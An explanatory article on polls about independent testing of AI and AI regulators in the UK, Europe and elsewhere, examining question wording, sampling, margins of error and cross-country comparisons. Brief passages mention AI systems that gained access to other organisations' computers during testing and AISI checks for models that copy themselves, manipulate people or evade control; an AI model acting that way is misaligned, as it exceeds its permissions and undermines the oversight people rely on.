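# Public support for independent AI testing and regulators in the UK, EU and other countries

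## What the polls ask about, and how to read them

Surveys in the UK, the EU and other countries outside the United States have found that large majorities want powerful artificial intelligence (AI) tested before the public can use it, and want an independent regulator to oversee the companies that build it. Most governments still rely on voluntary testing, in which a company agrees to let a public body examine its new model and would face no legal penalty for refusing.

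The size of the gap between the public and governments depends on exactly what pollsters asked. Headlines can present support for testing AI, for making testing compulsory or for licensing developers as support for AI regulation, but these measures would affect companies very differently.

### Five proposals

Reports of polls often run these together:

1. Outside experts test powerful AI. The idea leaves open who picks the experts and whether the developer may turn them away.
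2. A government institute tests it with the company's consent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has no legal power over companies, works this way.
3. The law requires a test before release. A company that skips the test breaks the law, though the law might let the company run the test itself and might set no pass mark.
4. An independent regulator, meaning a public body separate from companies and at arm's length from ministers, can demand information from a developer and stop a product.
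5. Developers need a licence. Without one, a company may not build or sell the most powerful models at all.

Someone can consistently support independent testing of AI and oppose licensing. For example, a woman in Leeds who runs a software firm with ten employees might agree that outside experts should test powerful AI, since she would never let a programmer sign off his own code. She might be happy for a government institute to do the testing, and think a legal duty to test is fair if it applies to the largest companies. But she might strongly oppose licensing, because she expects those companies to get their licences within a month and firms like hers to wait for years. A poll that asked only whether outside experts should test AI would count her as a supporter of AI regulation, and a campaigner for licensing could then cite her answer.

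Poll respondents make some of the same distinctions. In the *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, which the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation commissioned in October 2023, 76% of the British sample agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI, but only 62% supported evaluation by a government-backed safety institute. In *2025 Poll Results*, from a YouGov survey for the British campaign group ControlAI, 82% supported mandatory testing by AISI, 74% supported making AISI a regulator and 71% supported licensing. The results of the two polls can't be combined into a single scale. Mandatory testing had more support in 2025 than expert testing had in 2023, although it demands more of companies, and the pollster, year and wording had all changed.

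Summaries of polls can also combine separate proposals. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reported that 89% of UK adults in an Ada Lovelace Institute poll called independent regulation of AI important. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reported this as 89% support for an independent regulator "equipped with enforcement powers". The power to halt a harmful product was a separate item in that poll and also scored 89%, so the error did little harm, but it could do much more in a poll where the two items scored differently.

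A YouGov figure of 87% has also been described in two different ways. TIME's *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* described it as support for a law making developers prove their systems are safe before release, while ControlAI lists 87% beside the much vaguer phrase "a safety regime for AI development". A duty to prove safety is also stricter than a duty to test, because a developer could meet a testing duty by running every required test, even if the results were worrying.

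### What a test looks for, and whom a law can reach

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, so one that qualifies this year may be ordinary next year. Lawmakers who want to regulate frontier models therefore have to set a threshold and keep it up to date. Pollsters usually say "powerful AI" and leave respondents to decide what that means.

Before release, testers look for dangerous abilities and weak protections. The AI Security Institute studies how much a model can help with cyberattacks, how well its safeguards prevent misuse, and how reliably it behaves as intended. It also checks whether a model can copy itself, manipulate people or evade attempts to control it. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) also lists help with biology and chemistry. By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models, some before release and some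 after. It can test a model before release only if the developer gives it access.

Such tests measure what a model can do under the conditions the testers thought of. The AI Security Institute calls its evaluations an attempt to measure capabilities that may pose risks, and describes the science as new and rapidly evolving. Poll questions tend to imply that testing can do more. British respondents in 2023 judged whether experts should test powerful AI "to ensure it is safe", which no current test can do. Part of the 76% support may be for that assurance rather than for the testing itself.

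Jurisdiction also limits what a national regulator can do, because most developers of frontier models have their headquarters in the United States or China. If the UK made pre-release testing compulsory, Parliament could forbid companies to offer untested models to British customers and could fine a developer's London office. It could not send inspectors into a building in San Francisco without American cooperation, or stop the company from releasing the model elsewhere. The developer would have to choose between taking the test and leaving the British market. That choice would depend largely on how much the market was worth to it, so a bloc the size of the EU has more bargaining power than a single mid-sized country.

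Some risks would remain even under a law that every seller obeyed. A foreign developer can publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and anyone can then run a copy in Manchester with no seller to fine. A criminal overseas can also use a model that was never on sale in Britain to attack a British hospital.

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely American voters in June about working with other countries on AI standards. Respondents read that shared standards would keep companies from moving to countries with weaker rules, but also that such agreements could slow American developers while China carried on. After reading both arguments, 55% supported working with other countries, 26% opposed it and 19% were not sure. People who want strict testing can therefore still disagree about which government, or group of governments, should impose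 it.

### Who answers

For a probability panel, the pollster invites people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as all residential addresses. For an opt-in panel, people sign themselves up, often for small payments, and the pollster then weights the results to match the population. Both kinds can run online, as the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022) points out, so readers can't tell from the term "online poll" which kind was used. They can't tell from "nationally representative" either, because it often means only that the sample matches the population on age, sex and a few other traits.

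Most surveys of public opinion on AI don't use probability samples. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) found that only 18% of the 112 studies with available sampling information used them, while 43% used online samples with no quotas or adjustments. One British exception is NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, which reports a survey of a probability panel in November 2024.

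Fraudulent and automated answers are a newer problem for opt-in panels, as *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026) documents. In 2026, YouGov apologised for a study that had seemed to show young Britons returning to church, after finding enough fraudulent respondents in the sample to move the key result by a few points. Langer also cites a 2026 study of several panels in which 6% to about 20% of cases showed signs of AI bots, except in one panel, where the figure was 41%.

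If a poll found 82% support for mandatory testing, most real respondents would still support it even if every fake respondent had said yes. Support among real people would be about 78% if fakes made up 20% of the sample, and about 69% if they made up 41%. Fraud on that scale can create a false trend in something few people do, such as churchgoing among 20-year-olds, and it could easily spoil a comparison between two countries that differ by five points.

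### How the question is put

An agree/disagree item asks people whether they accept a statement. Some respondents tend to agree whatever the statement is, a habit that Lelkes and Weiss (2015), in *Much ado about acquiescence*, call acquiescence response bias. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* argues that this habit makes belief in false claims look more common than it is, and there is no reason to expect polls about AI to be free of the same bias.

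On an importance scale, people rate how much something matters to them. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* reports that 88% think it important that government or regulators can stop an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm. Respondents can rate many things as important without having to choose between them, so a high score does not measure what they would give up to get something.

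A trade-off question names a drawback or makes people choose. The mild form adds a clause naming the drawback to a statement. In the poll that Parker describes, 89% agreed that companies should hold back AI products until someone has proved them safe, "even if this slows things down". This is still an agree/disagree item, and the drawback is vague.

The more demanding form of question asks people to choose between two policies. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed pairs of invented regulatory proposals to 14,239 people in seven countries, including the UK, Germany, Brazil and India. Each proposal prioritised either safety or innovation, relied on either government or companies, and worked at either national or international level. Respondents chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones. That is a clear preference,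 though far from the near-unanimity of the agree/disagree items. The two figures should not be subtracted from each other, because one is a gap between choice rates and the other is a share of supporters.

The same respondents also scored each proposal separately from 1 to 7, and even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint. So people who prefer government oversight will often also approve of companies regulating themselves if that is the only option they are shown. A high score for one proposal is therefore weak evidence that the public rejects the alternatives.

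AIPI's poll allows a rough comparison of question formats within one sample. Three plain agree/disagree statements, including one that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", drew between 82% and 86% agreement. Several questions that presented arguments from both a supporter and a critic drew between 55% and 70% support. The topics differed, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to format, but support is likely to be somewhat lower when a question includes an opposing argument.

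A "don't know" option lets people without a view say so, but reports of the poll can leave them out. When AIPI asked voters to choose between voluntary and required government review of advanced models before release, 65% chose required review, 22% chose voluntary review and 14% were not sure. Excluding those who were not sure raises support for required review to 75%. Reports can also leave out people who chose a middle option. Dreksler and colleagues give the example of an official British survey in which 43% thought AI's risks and benefits were equal, 28% saw more risks and 14% saw more benefits. Reporting only the last two figures would suggest a pessimistic public.

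### The margin of error

The margin of error is the part of a poll's uncertainty that a formula can handle. It describes how far a result would bounce around if the pollster drew many random samples of the same size from the same population. For a simple random sample, in which everyone has an equal chance of selection, the usual formula is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A poll result's margin of error is 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n), where p is the share giving the answer, n is the number of respondents, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. In the Ada Lovelace poll of late 2025, 82% of 1,928 people supported mandatory safety testing, so the margin is 1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 1,928), or about 0.017. That is plus or minus 1.7 percentage points, a range from 80.3% to 83.7%. Subgroups have wider margins because they include fewer respondents.

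Weighting widens the margin of error. If a sample has too few young men, the pollster might count each one's answer twice, which makes the total depend more on which young men happened to be in the sample. In Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, the average margin across the test questions with 2,000 opt-in respondents was 1.3 points before weighting and 1.9 after the most common procedure. The same proportional increase would raise the 1.7 points above to about 2.5.

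Strictly, the margin-of-error formula does not apply to opt-in polls. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) restricts it to surveys in which each person has a known chance of selection. Pollsters can calculate a similar figure for opt-in samples, but only by making assumptions about the panel that they may not be able to check.

The figure also covers only random variation. If a panel attracts people who worry about technology more than the general public does, the whole range shifts upwards without getting wider. Pew Research Center compared opt-in results with 24 benchmarks and found an average total error, random and systematic together, of about 6.5 points with 2,000 respondents and 6.3 with 8,000. Most of the error therefore came from who was in the panels, and adding respondents from the same panels barely reduced it.

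The margin of error also excludes the effect of wording. The formula assumes that everyone hears the same question and estimates how well the sample represents the population on that question, so it cannot show how people would have answered a different one. In the 2023 survey, the result among the same British respondents was 14 points lower when the question referred to a government-backed institute instead of independent experts. Surveying ten thousand people would cut the margin in the Ada Lovelace example from 1.7 points to about 0.8, but it would not reduce any effect of the wording.

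## Surveys that put the same questions to several countries

Polls from different countries usually differ in wording, date and method, so a gap between their results may not reflect a difference in public opinion. Asking people in several countries the same questions in the same week removes most of those differences. The UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation commissioned such a survey on AI testing before Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

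### Nine countries in October 2023

The polling company Deltapoll interviewed 10,163 adults online between 9 and 13 October 2023 and weighted each national sample to represent that country's adults. It asked them how much they agreed or disagreed that "powerful AI should be tested by independent experts to ensure it is safe". It also asked about their support for a government-backed safety institute that would evaluate powerful AI "to test if it is safe". In every country, a majority agreed with the statement and a majority supported the institute.

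The government's summary gives exact percentages for four of the nine countries. For two of those four, it gives them for only one question. The rest are in the accompanying data tables. Where the table below shows a range, the country's result lies between the lowest and highest national figures.

| Country | People interviewed | Independent experts should test powerful AI | Would support evaluation by a government-backed institute | Gap in points |
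|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 1,090 | 76% | 62% | 14 |
| Singapore | 1,134 | 76% | 51–65% | 11 to 25 |
| Italy | 1,136 | 59–76% | 65% | −6 to 11 |
| Japan | 1,137 | 59% | 51% | 8 |
| Canada | 1,114 | 59–76% | 51–65% | −6 to 25 |
| France | 1,120 | 59–76% | 51–65% | −6 to 25 |
| Germany | 1,164 | 59–76% | 51–65% | −6 to 25 |
| South Korea | 1,142 | 59–76% | 51–65% | −6 to 25 |
| United States | 1,126 | 59–76% | 51–65% | −6 to 25 |

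Neither question mentioned a law or asked whether a company could refuse the test. The institute was also hypothetical, because the UK did not found its own until the following month. Respondents answered when ChatGPT was less than a year old, and they might answer differently now.

Support for testing was not always higher in countries where people were more worried about AI. In Singapore, Italy and South Korea, more respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks than thought the reverse. Yet Singapore tied with the UK for the highest support for expert testing, and Italy had the highest support for an institute. Japanese respondents leaned towards seeing more risks than benefits, but had the lowest support on both questions. People who expect a lot from AI may want it tested because they expect to rely on it.

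### How far apart Britain and Japan are

On expert testing, the UK was 17 points ahead of Japan. For a difference between two separate samples, the margin of error combines the uncertainty of both:

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂ × (1 − p₂) / n₂)

The figures were 76% of 1,090 people in the UK and 59% of 1,137 in Japan, a difference of 17 points. The margin of error on that difference is 1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 / 1,090 + 0.59 × 0.41 / 1,137), or about 3.8 points, so the true difference would be between about 13 and 21 points. If weighting widened the margin by as much as it did in Pew Research Center's tests of opt-in samples, the margin would be about 5.6 points, still much smaller than the difference.

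Chance alone would not produce a gap this large between the highest and lowest of the nine countries. But comparing only those two exaggerates the difference, because samples of this size would typically put them about 4 points apart even if opinion were identical in all nine.

On the institute question, the UK led Japan by 11 points, with a margin of error of about 4.1 points, so that difference is also larger than sampling error. Italy's 3-point lead over the UK is within its margin of about 4 points, so it is not good evidence that Italians were keener on a government institute than the British.

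These margins don't account for bias in who joined the panels. Deltapoll most likely used opt-in panels, since it reached more than a thousand people online in each of nine countries within five days. The average total error in Pew Research Center's tests was 6.5 points. If the British figure were too high by that amount and the Japanese figure too low by the same amount, the real difference on expert testing would be 4 points, and the difference on the institute would disappear, though errors in opposite directions like that are unlikely.

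### Why fewer people supported a government institute

The 14-point fall in Britain means that at least 14% of respondents there agreed with expert testing but did not say they would support an institute. The share could be higher, because some people may have supported an institute without agreeing with expert testing. However many people switched, the margin of error is under 5 points for Britain's fall and at most 5.5 points for Japan's smaller fall of 8 points, so both falls are too large to be explained by sampling error alone.

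Distrust of government is the obvious explanation. A review of the research by Dreksler and colleagues found general support for regulating AI, but low to middling trust in companies and governments to do it well. A survey of 21 countries in the same autumn found respondents divided over who should regulate the technology (Schwartz Reisman Institute, *New SRI/PEARL survey now published, reveals worldwide public opinion about AI*). Someone who wants AI tested but thinks ministers are incompetent, or too close to technology companies, would naturally be more willing to back the experts than the institute.

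Singapore fits this explanation badly. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, part of an annual Stanford University collection of AI statistics, reports that 81% of Singaporeans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly in 2025, against an average of 54% across the countries surveyed. If distrust were the main cause, Singapore should show little or no fall. In Deltapoll's survey, 76% of Singaporeans agreed with expert testing and no country exceeded 65% on the institute, so support in Singapore fell by at least 11 points. The trust figure comes from a different survey two years later, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that something besides distrust contributed to the fall.

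The wording could explain some of the difference. The first question offered an assurance of safety and stated a principle that few people would object to. The second proposed a new public body and described only an attempt to find out whether AI was safe. Someone might like the principle but wonder what the body would cost, or whether it could hire people who understood the models.

A cleaner experiment would split the sample at random and change only the name of the tester. Half the respondents would read that independent experts should test powerful AI to find out whether it is safe, and the other half the same sentence with "a government institute" in place of "independent experts". Any difference beyond sampling error would come from naming the government.

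### Low agreement is not the same as opposition

In Japan, 41% of respondents did not agree that independent experts should test powerful AI. This includes people who disagreed, people who chose a neutral answer and people who didn't know, and the summary gives no separate figures for these groups.

Many people in the same survey were uncommitted when Deltapoll asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea, and in no country did more than 13% disagree. At least 47% of Germans therefore took neither side. If a headline accurately reported that only 40% of Germans agreed, many readers would wrongly assume that most of the others disagreed.

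Differences in neutral answers could explain the whole gap between Britain and Japan on expert testing. Suppose 30% of Japanese respondents and 10% of British ones were neutral or said they didn't know. Then 84% of those who took a side would have agreed in each country. The 30% and 10% are invented, but the German result shows that a neutral share of 30% is quite possible. Whether to leave out neutral respondents depends on the purpose. A minister who wants to know how many people actively back testing should use the 59%, while one who wants to know how much resistance to expect needs the share who disagreed.

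A pollster can ask identical questions in nine countries and still measure slightly different things, because answering habits and translations vary. Researchers have often found that Japanese respondents choose the middle of a rating scale more than Americans do, whatever the topic. Translation can also shift answers if the word for "agree" is stronger in one language than in another.

Deltapoll's results give mixed evidence on how much habit mattered. Japan came last on both testing questions, as it would if Japanese respondents were more reluctant to agree. But Germany came last on extinction risk, and South Korea, whose respondents might be expected to share some of Japan's habits, came first. Habit probably explains part of Japan's low figures, but the published percentages don't show how much.

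One partial remedy is to compare answers within each country before comparing countries. If a habit lowered all Japanese answers by about the same amount, subtracting Japan's institute figure from its expert figure would cancel it out. The gap was 8 points in Japan and 14 in the UK, so by this measure the mention of government put off Japanese respondents no more than British ones, and perhaps less. The 6-point difference between the gaps could be within sampling error, depending on how many people switched answers in each direction.

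Neutral answers about AI are common in Europe as well as in Japan. A poll of nine Western countries, described in YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, found that between 33% and 40% felt neither positive nor negative about AI. According to Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*, between 41% and 45% of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know when asked about AI's merits. Those questions were about AI in general, and people may well have firmer views on testing it.

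### An independent authority in 11 countries

In spring 2024, researchers asked people in 11 countries about an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports majority support in every country, from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the UK. This question comes much closer to measuring support for an independent regulator than either of Deltapoll's, but it did not cover testing or specify whether the authority could stop a product.

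Deltapoll found that Italians were the most supportive of a government-backed institute, just ahead of the British. In the later survey, the UK was at the top, at least 15 points ahead, and Italy was near the bottom. The surveys differed in year, sample and questions, so the change in rankings does not show that people's opinions changed.

The word "independent" may matter more in Britain. British support was 76% for independent experts and more than 80% for an independent authority, but 62% for a government-backed institute. An authority that regulates companies would have more power over them than an institute that evaluates models, so British respondents do not seem to have been avoiding strong measures. Italian support was about the same for the institute and the authority. Ranking countries by their support for AI regulation from one question could therefore be misleading.

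The 2024 survey also shows that people can want regulation for very different reasons. Sacchi and Buzzelli gave respondents different scenarios about AI in the workplace. Demand for strict rules was highest when jobs disappeared and firms made no extra profit, and it fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. Left-wing respondents wanted stricter rules than right-wing ones, but the scenario changed opinions across the political spectrum. Someone who supports an AI authority because she fears losing her call-centre job may have no view on whether AISI should test a frontier model's ability to help with biological weapons, so campaigners for pre-release testing cannot assume that she supports them.

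### Newer surveys of regulation and trust

The largest of the newer surveys is *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* reports that 70% believed AI regulation was needed. The survey also found that 83% expected a wide range of benefits from AI and 46% were willing to trust AI systems.

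Some people who think AI needs regulation may not want more of it. Jersey Finance's *Global Study* reports that 43% of respondents thought current regulation was adequate. Added to the 70% who thought AI needs regulation, that makes 113%, so at least 13% must have held both views. Those people might oppose a new testing law while counting towards the 70%. Most respondents did not call current rules adequate, though some of them may not have known what the rules were.

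The Melbourne study asked who should regulate AI and compared the answers across countries. The closest it came to testing was its coverage of assurance mechanisms, which are ways of showing that a system works as it should. A company can carry out some of these itself while the system is already in use, so support for assurance is not the same as support for outside testing before release. The 70% figure is for regulation in general and doesn't show which rules people had in mind.

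Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* used stronger samples and asked the narrower question of whether people trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. The Center surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, by telephone in 13, face to face in ten, and through a probability panel in Australia. In March, it put its questions on regulation to another 3,605 people in the United States.

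Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) found that trust in one's own country to regulate AI ranged from 22% in Greece to 89% in India. Americans were almost evenly split, with 44% trusting their country and 47% not. Across the surveyed countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI and 34% distrusted it. The medians for trust and distrust were 37% and 48% for the United States, and 27% and 60% for China.

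None of these questions is about testing, or about whether a regulator should exist. A Greek who distrusts her government would count as distrustful in this survey, but she may want a regulator that ministers cannot interfere with. An Indian may trust his government because he expects it to leave companies alone. The share of people who trust their country to regulate AI therefore does not measure support for regulation.

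Many of the answers probably reflect general feelings about government. Only 14% of Indians had heard or read a lot about AI, yet 89% trusted India to regulate it. Pew Research Center also found that in many countries, trust in national regulation was related to party affiliation or support for the governing coalition. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and people leaning Republican trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and people leaning Democratic. A change of government could reverse those figures even if opinions about AI stayed the same.

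Answers to questions about trust depend on wording and method as much as answers to questions about testing do. Stanford HAI found that 31% of Americans in 2025 trusted their government to regulate AI "responsibly", the lowest share of any country in that comparison. Pew Research Center found that 44% trusted their country to regulate AI "effectively", twice the share in Greece. Some Americans may think their country could regulate AI well but doubt that the current administration would. The samples also differed, so it isn't possible to say how much of the 13-point difference came from the wording.

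Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compiles many of these results, including those from the Melbourne and Pew surveys. A figure that appears both there and in the original study is therefore a single piece of evidence.

More recent surveys have concentrated on how people feel about AI. In June 2026, GZERO Media (2026) reported a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British research firm Public First. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. Net opinion on whether AI would improve society was most negative in the United States and Canada and most positive in Nigeria. In September, Chalfant (2026) reported that positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries that Gallup had polled. These headline results do not concern testing or regulators, and support for either can't be inferred from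 them. Deltapoll's Singaporean respondents, for example, were among the most optimistic about AI and also among the most likely to want experts to test it.

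## The Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institute surveys in the UK

Two British research bodies, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, surveyed the public about AI in 2022 and 2024. Both surveys used probability panels, so they are more reliable evidence of British opinion than the UK part of Deltapoll's survey. They covered laws, regulators and the power to stop a harmful product, but not a legal duty to test AI before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute asked about mandatory testing in its own poll in late 2025.

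### The two samples

The polling company Kantar ran the first survey in November and December 2022. It drew a random sample from its panel of about 25,000 adults in England, Scotland and Wales, and 4,010 people completed the questionnaire. *How do people feel about AI?*, by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, notes that OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after interviewing began, so the answers reflect opinion before the surge of interest in chatbots.

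For the second survey, NatCen invited 5,650 members of its panel between 25 October and 24 November 2024, and 3,513 (62%) took part, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?*, which has the same title as the first report. NatCen interviewed 222 people by telephone because they didn't use the internet or preferred the phone. An online opt-in poll would have missed the people without internet access.

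The 62% describes only the last stage of recruitment. NatCen recruits its panel through earlier random surveys, such as the British Social Attitudes survey. Some people refuse those surveys, and others take part but decline to join the panel. If people who distrust official-sounding institutions refuse more often, the panel will contain too few of them, and weighting by age, sex or income will only partly correct for that.

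Surveys often miss people on low incomes, people with few digital skills, and Black and Asian people, so NatCen invited extra people from these groups. It then gave each of their answers less weight so that the national figures would still match the population. The panel had only 353 Black members. NatCen invited all of them, and 198 responded. Only 73 respondents were aged 18 to 24, so a result for that group alone has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, before accounting for weighting.

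The second survey also included Northern Ireland, which the first had left out, so the 2022 results describe Britain and the 2024 results describe the UK. This makes little difference to the national figures, because only 156 respondents, about 4% of the sample, lived in Northern Ireland. If 72% of the UK sample gave a particular answer, and all 156 were among them, the figure for the rest of the sample would still be about 71%.

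### What would make people more comfortable

Respondents to both surveys chose which of several things, if any, would make them "more comfortable with AI technologies being used". The most popular option both times was laws and regulations to "prohibit certain uses of technologies, and guide the use of all AI technologies", which 62% chose in 2022 and 72% in 2024. A procedure for appealing to a human against an AI decision came second, with 59% and then 65%.

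Sampling error does not explain the 10-point rise, which has a margin of error of about 2 points, or about 3 if weighting widened it by half. Changes in the survey method might explain part of it. The 2024 survey used a different polling company and panel, and offered eight options instead of seven. The questions before this one also changed. In 2022 each person considered nine of 17 uses of AI, while in 2024 everyone considered the same eight.

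The appeals option rose by 6 points over the same period, so respondents in 2024 may just have selected more options. But people had also become more worried about AI, which would give them a reason to want more rules. The share concerned about its use in deciding who qualifies for welfare benefits rose from 44% to 59%. The Ada Lovelace Institute treats comparisons between the two surveys as indicative of trends, not conclusive evidence of change. Demand for rules probably grew, though perhaps by less than 10 points.

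Saying that a law would make you more comfortable is also different from wanting one. A shopkeeper who would feel easier about facial recognition cameras if a law governed them would count towards the 72%, even if he thought the law would cost businesses more than it was worth. A woman who wants Parliament to ban driverless cars might leave the box empty because no rule would make her comfortable with them. The 72% could therefore be higher or lower than the share who want new legislation. We also can't use it to work out how many people oppose legislation, since respondents who left the box empty may have had no view.

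Respondents were probably not thinking mainly about frontier models either. Before the questions on regulation, the NatCen survey had covered facial recognition in policing, cancer scans, loan applications, benefit claims, robotic carers, driverless cars, mental health chatbots and large language models such as ChatGPT. Someone who then chose laws and regulations may have wanted, for example, a ban on computers deciding benefit claims. The option's wording included prohibiting some uses and guiding the rest, but not testing.

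Much of the coverage presented a finding about comfort as a demand for laws. UKTN's *British public demands AI laws despite government's hands off approach, survey finds* (2025) reported the result accurately in its first sentence but not in its headline. NatCen itself summarised the finding as 72% who "support laws regulating AI use". Most respondents may support or even demand such laws, but the survey did not measure either.

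### Political views matter less than income

Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) used the 2024 answers to examine whether views on regulation vary with people's politics. Their chapter in the 42nd British Social Attitudes report (*BSA 42*) analyses answers from the same 3,513 people, so it isn't a second survey showing support for regulation.

The researchers used standard questions about political values to place respondents on two scales, one from left to right and one from libertarian to authoritarian. They then compared the third of respondents at each end of each scale. The table gives the share of each group who said an option would make them more comfortable with AI.

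| Option | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulations | 76% | 70% | 77% | 67% |
| Assurance that a government regulator has deemed the AI acceptable | 58% | 55% | 58% | 54% |

Majorities in all four groups chose both options. The gap between left and right was small, with the right-wing third only 6 points behind on laws and 3 on the regulator. The researchers had expected a wider gap, partly because people on the right tend to favour deregulation. A politician who proposed AI regulation would therefore not obviously be adopting one side's policy.

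The second option is the closest either survey comes to measuring support for outside testing, because a regulator could hardly declare a system acceptable without examining it. In every group, it was 13 to 19 points less popular than laws and regulations. Deltapoll found a similar drop in 2023 when it asked about a government-backed institute instead of independent experts. The word "government" may have put people off again, or respondents may have found a general promise of laws more reassuring than approval by an official, who might make a mistake.

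Income and digital skills were more strongly related to people's answers than politics was. Sippy and colleagues estimated the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant, including age, ethnicity and education. People with a monthly household income above £1,500, adjusted for household size, had about 1.7 times the odds of choosing laws and regulations as people below that level. For example, if 65% of people on lower incomes chose laws, the model would predict that about 76% of otherwise similar people on higher incomes would too. Having basic digital skills made about the same difference.

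This result is strange if the question measures demand for regulation. People on lower incomes were less positive about AI than people on higher incomes and more likely to feel that their concerns outweighed its benefits, so one might expect them to be keener on laws. Perhaps they want protection as much as anyone but doubt that a law would provide it, as someone who has spent months fighting a wrong decision about their welfare benefits reasonably could. Respondents with fewer digital skills may also have ticked fewer boxes whatever the options were. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that poorer people are more willing to leave AI companies unregulated.

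### Who should be responsible for safety

Both surveys also included the question "Who do you think should be most responsible for ensuring AI is used safely?" In 2022, 41% chose an independent regulator, the most popular answer. In 2024, 58% chose an independent regulator and 58% chose the companies developing the technology.

Much of that rise could come from a change in the question's format. Respondents in 2022 could choose at most two answers, but the 2024 results suggest that respondents that year could choose more. With a limit of two, the shares for all the answers could total at most 200%. In Wales, four answers other than the regulator totalled 155%: companies (50%), scientists and researchers (37%), international standards bodies (36%) and an oversight committee with citizen involvement (32%). That would leave at most 45% for the regulator, the government and the organisations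 using AI combined, but the regulator alone had 58% across the UK.

The executive summary of the 2024 results reports that 58% believed both an independent regulator and AI companies should be responsible. The main text reports separately that 58% chose an independent regulator and 58% chose AI companies. The share who chose both could therefore be anything from 16% to 58%, and would be 58% only if exactly the same people chose each option.

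The results by age rule that out. Respondents aged 18 to 44 chose companies more often than a regulator, while those over 55 did the reverse. If the same people had chosen both answers, the two shares would be equal in every age group. So the share who held the view described in the executive summary must be below 58%, though it isn't possible to say by how much.

The age pattern is fairly solid because it appeared in both surveys. In 2022, 43% of people aged 18 to 24 chose companies and 25% chose a regulator, compared with 15% and 52% of those aged 65 to 74. The 2024 sample had very few people under 25, but it had 1,090 aged 18 to 44.

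The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute suggest that younger people expect more of developers because they have more experience of technology and its harms. This doesn't necessarily mean that they trust companies to regulate themselves. "Responsible" can mean that a company should be in charge of safety, or that it should take the blame when something goes wrong. People who blame companies may be more willing to have a regulator watch them. When YouGov asked in 2026 about AI systems that had gained access to other organisations' computers during testing, 56% held the company most responsible and 61% supported stricter government regulation of testing.

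In Northern Ireland, 48% wanted an oversight committee with citizen involvement, compared with 30% to 32% in the other three UK nations, and fewer people chose an independent regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that people there may be more familiar with citizens' assemblies or may trust other bodies less. The sample was small, but even an 8-point margin of error would not explain the whole gap. People might accept forms of outside oversight other than an independent regulator, and a poll that offered no alternative would miss this.

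### The power to stop a product

The 2024 survey added a question about specific powers. It asked how important it was for the government or independent regulators to be able to:

- halt a product that is doing harm
- keep watch on the risks that AI systems pose
- set safety standards
- obtain information from developers about the safety of their systems

Eighty-eight percent of respondents called the first of these powers important. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that over 75% answered "very important" for the four as a group. Few people said they didn't know, which suggests that most had no difficulty forming a view.

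The institute describes the first power in two ways. In its list of the powers, a regulator could stop a product "if it causes harm", but where the institute reports the 88%, the regulator could act if a product posed "a risk of serious harm to the public". Under the first wording, a regulator might have to wait until a chatbot had given dangerous medical advice to real patients. Only the second would let it act on a worrying test result and keep a dangerous model off the market before anyone was hurt. Many respondents would probably have supported either version.

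Even the second version does not include a duty to test. A regulator could have full power to stop a product and still learn about its faults only from newspapers and complaints. Of the four powers, the right to obtain safety information comes closest to testing. It would let a regulator see the results of any tests a developer had run, but if the developer had run none, the regulator might learn nothing.

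The Ada Lovelace Institute's news release also broadened the result, presenting the figure of over 75% as support for putting public bodies, rather than companies, in charge of overseeing AI safety. The survey had asked how important certain powers were, and a person can think it important for a regulator to monitor risks while expecting companies to do most of the safety work.

### The poll of late 2025

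The Ada Lovelace Institute's later poll of 1,928 adults living in the UK covered regulation in more detail, including mandatory testing. *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates* (Hersey, 2025) reported the results on 5 December, a day after the technology minister effectively dismissed a general AI bill. Parker, who works for the institute, dates the poll only to late 2025. She calls it nationally representative but doesn't name the panel, so we can't assume it is as strong as the 2024 survey.

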